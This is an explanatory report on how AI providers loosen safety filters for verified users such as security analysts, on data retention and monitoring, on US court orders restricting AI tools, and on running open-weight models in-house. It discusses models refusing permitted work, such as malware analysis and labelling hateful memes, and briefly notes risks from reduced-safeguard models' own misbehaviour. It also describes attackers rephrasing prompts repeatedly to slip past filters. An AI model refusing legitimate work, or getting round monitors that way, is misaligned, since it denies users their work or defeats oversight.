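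OpenAI reorganized its access levels in August as part of Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the cybersecurity filters, and covers malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find and test vulnerabilities. Since September 1, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI introduced its newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5 and offers it through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set, which is a clear concern after the Hugging Face break-in.

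### Removing a filter or training another model

A provider can loosen safeguards by turning off the filter around a model or by training a version that refuses less. OpenAI has tested both on requests for advanced offensive security work, such as bypassing a login system or combining several exploits.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary, with filters | 1.5% |
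| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused nearly everything. Lawyers approved to turn off Azure's filters can face the same problem.

These figures are limited evidence about malware analysis, however. OpenAI chose requests that its general model is supposed to refuse, and it recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. If the model would explain malware and only the filter blocks the answer, removing the filter could solve most of the analyst's problem. OpenAI hasn't published a completion rate for malware analysis.

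Training a separate model has drawbacks too. OpenAI has to repeat the training for each new generation, and the result may be worse at other parts of the job. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the other OpenAI models on every task, but OpenAI said in its announcement that the model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Threat analysts write a lot of reports, so they might prefer the general model even if they had access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

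Turning off a filter also leaves the model's own refusals in place, and the provider can turn the filter back on for one customer without affecting anyone else. A model trained to complete 95% of offensive requests offers much less protection if the wrong person gets access. In experiments by Maskey and colleagues on small models, reducing refusals generally also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. That justifies stricter checks for the specialized models and is a good reason to give malware analysts the general model without filters whenever that is enough.

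### How far blocks have fallen

Anthropic published the most specific figure when it released Fable 5.1 in September. It reported 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with the previous Fable 5 safeguards. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* defines the figure this way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as a reduction that some users could see.

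The figure is an average for programming sessions, most of which have nothing to do with malware. It counts correct interventions as well as mistaken ones. The comparison is with the safeguards that Fable 5.1 replaced, so some of the improvement may only reverse the damage done by the stricter classifier that Anthropic added in June.

The percentage can't be converted into a number of blocks because no starting rate has been published. Anthropic's launch estimate of under 5% of sessions rerouted doesn't help, because it also covers biology and chemistry, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If an analyst's typical session had ten interventions before, a 60% cut would leave four, still enough to interrupt an investigation repeatedly.

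Biology safeguards improved more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Both improvements reached ordinary users, with no verification required, so they show what better filters can achieve but provide no evidence about the effect of verified access.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how much less often approved users get blocked when they analyze malware. A team can measure the difference by running the same past cases, including long attack logs, before and after approval.

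### Should providers judge the user or the text?

The reasoning behind both programs runs roughly as follows:

1. The text of a security request often doesn't reveal whether the person means harm.
2. Facts about the person, such as their job and their authority to test a system, reveal more.
3. Providers can check those facts well enough.
4. Providers can also detect people who pass the check and then misuse their access.
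5. So giving verified users looser safeguards helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

The claim about text is strongest for offensive testing, where a request to demonstrate an exploit can be word for word the same whether it comes from a company's own tester or a thief. It is weaker for malware analysis, because "what does this program do?" and "make this program harder to detect" are different requests, and Anthropic's categories separate them. The improvements in Fable's filters suggest that many blocks came from misclassifying requests that weren't very ambiguous. Better filters would help even unverified malware analysts.

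Verification can still help when the filter can't be made accurate enough, but identity is only indirect evidence of intent. A passport doesn't show where a malware sample came from or what the analyst will do with the explanation. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Defense Access, it relies more on the applicant's description of the work, which seems reasonable because malware analysis carries less risk than breaking into a system.

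Even an imperfect check can considerably reduce the share of criminals among the people given access. Suppose 10,000 people want help with malware and 100 of them are criminals. If verification rejects 90 of the criminals and a fifth of the legitimate users, it admits 10 criminals and 7,920 legitimate users, so the share of criminals falls from 1% to about 0.13%. But the other 1,980 legitimate users are left with the ordinary filters, so the case for verification depends partly on who they are and how much the filters hinder them.

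#### Stolen accounts and unreliable agents

Providers check a person once, but the account may be in use for years. A criminal who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards, so it is more valuable to steal than an ordinary one. The login rules address this risk. Under a seven-day limit, for example, a stolen API key can work for up to a week, and Anthropic's December change is meant to close that gap. But on Anthropic's Team plan, approval extends to every user in the organization, so a criminal can get the same access by stealing the least careful employee's account as by stealing the analyst's.

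OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds monitoring as a second safeguard, including checks against threat intelligence to find accounts that someone may have taken over. Both programs limit zero data retention because monitoring requires the provider to see what customers submit. A firm with confidential client files may find that limit harder to accept than the identity check.

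Verifying users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI itself was running the models. OpenAI now acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from their own misbehavior as well as from misuse. For malware analysis, a fairly simple remedy is to disconnect the model from the internet and the company's other systems, since it can explain a program without them.

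#### Small teams and foreign teams

An individual with a photo ID, a phone and a paid plan can apply for Defense Access. Firms that want Red Team Access face larger obstacles. A new company with only one certified tester would fail the test for small firms, even if its work was excellent.

Many of the organizations most exposed to attacks have no analysts. OpenAI says small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't operate these models themselves, and it plans to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the $1 billion OpenAI committed in September to subsidized access, training and support for essential services. Anthropic's requirement of separate approval for client work is less favorable to these organizations because it adds a step for the outside firms they hire.

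Being outside the United States doesn't rule out access. In September, OpenAI gave Ukraine access to its Daybreak tools to help protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* (Abdullahi, 2026). But Ukraine's access doesn't show how a small company in a less favored country would fare. In its October explanation, Anthropic said it considered the legal environment in which an applicant operates, which a company can't change by submitting better evidence.

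#### Dependence on the provider

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI likewise reserves the power to lower a user's tier or remove access when it detects abuse. Providers need some power like this, because verification would be little use if they couldn't act on a stolen account. But malware analysis can look like abuse, and a mistaken suspension during an attack could harm the defender far more than a mistaken refusal on an ordinary day. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is little help to a team under attack.

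The provider's willingness to grant access may not be enough either. In June, Anthropic's selected partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, despite their earlier vetting. A group of American organizations got it back two weeks later, only after the government approved them.

Despite these objections, an analyst whose work is blocked has a good reason to apply for verified access, and should do so before an emergency, since even the two-day target is slow compared with the hours Hugging Face took to reconstruct the attack against it. But a team that can't work without its provider's approval has replaced one kind of interruption with a rarer and more serious one. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident, which would also keep the attackers' data and any stolen passwords in-house.

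## Confidentiality, monitoring and models run in-house

A provider that loosens its safeguards for a customer usually wants to monitor that customer more closely, since monitoring can catch someone who passed the initial check and then misused their access. Many customers who need looser safeguards can't easily accept monitoring that lets the provider's staff read their files. A law firm may hold documents under a court order that limits who can see them, an investigator's files may name witnesses, and an archive may have promised survivors that only approved researchers would read their testimony.

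### Why providers keep the data

A filter that checks one request at a time can fail to catch misuse that spans many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who keeps rewording a prompt slightly, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitoring system needs a record of earlier requests to find patterns like these.

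Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept business customers' inputs and outputs on its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. By default, this includes customers with zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not store their inputs and outputs. They can keep that agreement for other Claude models, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, not in any workspace with access to Fable or Mythos. A law firm could use Opus for confidential files and Fable for everything else, as long as it did so in separate workspaces.

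Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records that they did. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. This protection is reasonable for most customers but weakest for disturbing material, because a folder of threats or malware is more likely to trigger a flag than a folder of invoices. An outsider is therefore more likely to read it, and Anthropic is more likely to keep it.

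Customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must accept data retention even on Opus and Sonnet, unless Anthropic has exempted them from retention on Fable or Mythos. Exempt customers can use the program without retention, but only for internal work. A firm that analyzes malware for clients therefore can't rely on the exemption for that work, although its clients' files may be more sensitive than its own. OpenAI's Daybreak program also doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI approves separately.

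### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can choose modified abuse monitoring, which keeps their content out of those logs, or zero data retention, which also stops OpenAI's main text services from storing responses.

Some features store data under either agreement. According to OpenAI, its file storage and its batch service, which processes many requests as one job, aren't eligible for zero data retention and keep material until the customer deletes it. A lawyer with 200,000 emails might well choose the batch service and leave copies on OpenAI's servers despite the agreement. OpenAI's moderation filter stores nothing, so a moderator who uses only that filter doesn't have this problem.

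Suspected images of child sexual abuse are another exception to zero data retention. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for them and keeps flagged images for manual review, because US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material.

Anthropic's agreements have exceptions too. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may store the text itself to comply with the law or combat misuse.

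OpenAI may also withdraw a model from these agreements for a particular customer, with written notice. It may then store the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. A firm that relies on zero data retention should decide in advance what it would do if it received this notice mid-case.

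### Less monitoring on Azure

Microsoft treats looser filters and lighter monitoring as separate requests. By default, Azure's monitoring system scores customers on how often harmful material appears in their traffic, how severe it is, and whether they seem to intend harm. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score. Microsoft employees may read flagged samples that an AI reviewer can't judge with enough confidence.

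Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring avoid the human review. In guidance from 2025, Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" as a result, and told these customers to be ready to respond to notices of suspected abuse. Microsoft didn't specify in the warning whether it might miss more abuse or wrongly suspect more customers.

For an archive of war crimes testimony, being wrongly suspected is the greater worry. Its files would score high for both volume and severity, and the archive would have given up the human review that might have recognized them as testimony. Microsoft usually lets customers explain before it suspends them, except in severe or recurring cases, so the archive would benefit from having a non-confidential description of the project ready.

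Only a limited group of customers, mainly those with a Microsoft account team, can make either request. Microsoft says the criteria for turning off abuse monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models. In effect, Microsoft accepts less monitoring of customers it already knows, which helps a large law firm much more than an independent historian.

### Monitoring data in the customer's own storage

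In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with a system OpenAI was testing that would look for misuse across requests without OpenAI retaining the data. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened a public beta in November.

Anthropic's system lets customers keep their inputs and outputs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a case for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations.

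According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated customers wanted their own people to review flags because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents. The new system removes much of a law firm's objection to monitoring, but it doesn't change the model's behavior, so requests can still be blocked. A security analyst whose malware reports trigger a classifier would still have to apply for verified access. Anthropic plans to let eligible members of that program use customer-controlled storage once the system is generally available.

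OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives an alert with the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Staff can't see the content even after an alert, but the customer can choose to share some of it in an appeal.

That choice could be difficult for a law firm preparing a case against human traffickers. If the system flagged the firm, OpenAI would see only a category and a severity, which might be the same if a trafficker had sent the files. To clear its account, the firm might have to show OpenAI documents that it isn't allowed to share. A general description of the case might be enough, but the firm should settle this with OpenAI before uploading the evidence.

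Customer-controlled review also protects less against a dishonest customer, because alerts sent only to the customer's security team won't stop misuse by the people who run that team. OpenAI's limited alert partly addresses this problem, and both companies still check individual requests automatically.

### Court orders on AI tools

A judge may find a provider's terms inadequate even if a law firm accepts them. In US lawsuits, a protective order limits what each side may do with information it receives from the other. In March 2026, two federal courts used such orders to restrict AI tools.

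One case involved Archie Morgan, who was suing the company V2X for discrimination without a lawyer and had apparently put confidential documents into an AI tool. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell ordered Morgan to name the tool. The judge also barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless its provider's contract met certain conditions. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, gives the full clause, which requires the contract to do the following:

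1. Prohibit the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model."
2. Prohibit disclosure to third parties unless the service depends on it, and hold any such third party to equally strict rules.
3. Allow the user to have all confidential information deleted on request.

Anyone who uses AI under this clause must also keep written evidence of these terms.

Providers' monitoring could conflict with the right to deletion. Anthropic keeps data from Fable for at least 30 days by default, and may keep flagged data longer, so if a lawyer asked it to delete a document on the second day, it might not do so. The first condition is also ambiguous, because it could prohibit all storage or only storage for training. A firm with zero data retention would largely avoid both problems if it didn't use features that store files.

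Morgan had proposed a rule banning uploads to any service whose terms allow training on the data or "internal human-in-the-loop review." The judge rejected the proposal because its main requirement, a "secure, closed-circuit environment," addressed unauthorized access more than the risks of widely available AI tools. The judge also rejected V2X's version as "over-engineered." The judge's own clause doesn't expressly mention review by a provider's staff, so lawyers will have to argue over whether such review is acceptable.

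The judge acknowledged that the order would rule out most free or cheap AI tools for confidential material. ACEDS's *AI Work Product and the Protective Order Problem* quotes the judge as admitting that this "disadvantages pro se litigants," meaning people without lawyers. V2X had interviewed or taken statements from more than 30 witnesses. If it marked those statements confidential, Morgan couldn't give them to an ordinary chatbot, even one that would summarize them without refusing. Morgan could still use AI for work that doesn't involve uploading confidential information, as the National Law Review points out.

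In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas went further, later barring the parties from putting any document produced in discovery into a public AI tool, whether or not it was confidential. The court's original order required a party that wanted to use AI on confidential material to notify the other side and allow objections, use a secure environment, and delete the material when the case ended.

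According to Bush, the court's reasons included that data is practically impossible to retrieve from open AI tools, that European privacy law might be violated, and that some defendants' operations counted as critical infrastructure. The court also expected the ban to improve discovery. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) quotes the court's concern that without the ban, parties might hand over too few documents or redact too much. A plaintiff might therefore receive more evidence under the ban but have fewer tools for reading it.

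Courts have also used other wording. In a 2025 case, a federal court in Minnesota banned uploads of confidential data to any generative AI platform. In two criminal cases that year, a federal court in Washington State banned AI tools that let anyone who hadn't agreed to be covered by the order retain rights to the data. Bush considers the *Morgan* conditions the best default for complex civil cases because enterprise contracts can often meet them, while few providers would agree to be covered by an order in a particular case.

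### Running an open-weight model in-house

An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its files to an outside company, which should make the Washington orders easy to satisfy. No outside filter checks the files, no provider monitors the account, and nobody can withdraw the model in the middle of an investigation.

The *Morgan* clause fits locally run models less well, because it requires certain promises in a contract with the AI provider, and someone who downloads a free model usually has no such contract. A judge would probably accept a model that sends nothing to its developer. Asking for wording that expressly permits locally run models would still be safer, and the Minnesota ban is a further reason to do so.

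The hardware cost depends mostly on the size of the model. The memory needed just to hold a model is approximately

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} = \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

At four bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop graphics card can provide. A model with 120 billion needs about 60 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs about 500, which requires a server with several specialized processors. Long documents require more memory because the model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed. Renting a server avoids the purchase but puts the files on another company's machines.

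The loss of quality is harder to estimate. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that fights antisemitism, describes open models as typically smaller and less powerful than commercial ones. That may not matter for every task; an open-weight model was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation. A historian translating a rare language might lose more by switching, and can find out by running the same sample of documents through both kinds of model.

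#### In-house models can still refuse

ADL gave 17 open models ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts asked for material such as Holocaust denial, bomb-making instructions and the addresses of synagogues along with the nearest gun stores. ADL then calculated a "guardrail score," which can be written as

$$G = W_R R + (1 - W_R - W_E)(1 - H) + W_E(1 - E)$$

Here *R* is the share of responses that were refusals, *H* the share with harmful content, and *E* the share with evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only." *W*<sub>R</sub> and *W*<sub>E</sub> are the weights for refusals and evasions. A model that refuses everything has *R* = 1 and *H* = *E* = 0, so it gets a perfect score of 1.

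OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99, partly because it refused nearly every time. ADL recognized that this inflated the score and left the model out of most of its results. ADL thought only five of the ten prompts should always be refused, so gpt-oss-20b must also have refused some that a model could have answered safely. A downloaded model may therefore still refuse safe requests. But ADL prompted the models for new content, so the test doesn't measure how often gpt-oss-20b would refuse to translate or classify a supplied document.

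A model can also soften a passage without notice, wherever it runs. The organization can switch to another open model or retrain its current one, though retraining may also weaken refusals the organization wants to keep.

#### Weaker protection against misuse

In the ADL's tests, most of the open models produced harmful material at least sometimes. On average, 68% of responses to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers were harmful, as were 44% of responses to the prompt about synagogues and gun stores, although the addresses were often wrong. The average for Holocaust denial was 14%.

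These rates are approximate. ADL searched for words such as "murder" and "racist," which can also appear in a responsible answer, though it added some human review. It didn't report the models' settings, and it describes the work as an exploratory case study.

The comparison with commercial models is less one-sided than ADL's overall conclusion suggests.

| Model | Type | Guardrail score | Refused |
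|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 0.94 | 82% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Open | 0.84 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | Commercial | 0.75 | 69% |
| Gemma-3 (Google) | Open | 0.57 | Not given |

GPT-5 scored lower than the best open model in the main results, and ADL counted 26% of its responses as harmful. ADL suggests this may be partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. Refusals therefore don't clearly distinguish commercial models from open ones. A more consistent difference is that a commercial provider can add filters, monitor accounts and suspend users, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

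An organization that runs its own model has to take over some of the monitoring and security work that a provider would otherwise do. A law firm could limit access to the people on one case and log their requests. A malware team could keep the machine running the model off the internet. These measures are manageable for a team of five but harder for a large newsroom. Running a model in-house doesn't make it lawful to possess images of child sexual abuse.

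### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What is looser | Who can see the data | What remains blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, without approval | Any customer | Filter thresholds | Microsoft staff, for some flagged samples | High-severity text |
| Azure, with approval | Mainly customers with an account team | Filters, partly or fully off | No human reviewers, if Microsoft also approves modified monitoring | Sexual content involving minors |
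| Google's adjustable filters | Any customer | Four filters, off by default on recent models | Depends on the service and contract | Child exploitation and other severe harms |
| Amazon Nova | Approved businesses | Moderation in four areas | Amazon, for suspected child abuse images | Content that endangers children or privacy |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Verified security teams and individuals | Cybersecurity safeguards | Approved Anthropic staff, for flagged data, unless the customer is exempt | Prohibited uses, and other subjects such as biology |
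| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | Cybersecurity refusals on some models | OpenAI, for up to 30 days by default | Cyber abuse and other restricted subjects |
| Customer-controlled monitoring data | Eligible organizations | Nothing | The customer's staff and the provider's automated systems | Same as before |
| Vendor with negotiated access | The vendor's customers | Filters the provider agreed to remove | The vendor, and possibly the model provider | Depends on the vendor's agreement |
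| Open-weight model in-house | Anyone with suitable hardware | No outside filters | Only the organization | Whatever the model itself refuses |

The model can still refuse under any of these arrangements. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organization has the higher Daybreak Red access.

None of these programs loosens safeguards for users because they are verified historians, content moderators or lawyers. Verified access is mostly for computer security work, although Forrester reported in June that approved biology researchers could use Mythos 5. Azure and Amazon can approve customers in other fields, but a historian whose university has a Microsoft account team might qualify where an equally serious independent scholar would not.

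Checking that a user belongs to one of these professions should be feasible, since bar associations keep lists of lawyers and universities list their staff. Anthropic already verifies the lead researchers of scientific teams for free and discounted subscriptions. It is harder to decide which restrictions a program for these users would loosen. Many of the blocks on Osman Agha's memoir came from filters that Google now leaves off by default, so a historian using a recent Gemini model may not need verification to avoid them. GPT-5's refusals to label hateful memes apparently came from the model itself, so verifying a moderator's identity wouldn't be enough, and the moderator would need a model trained to do that work.
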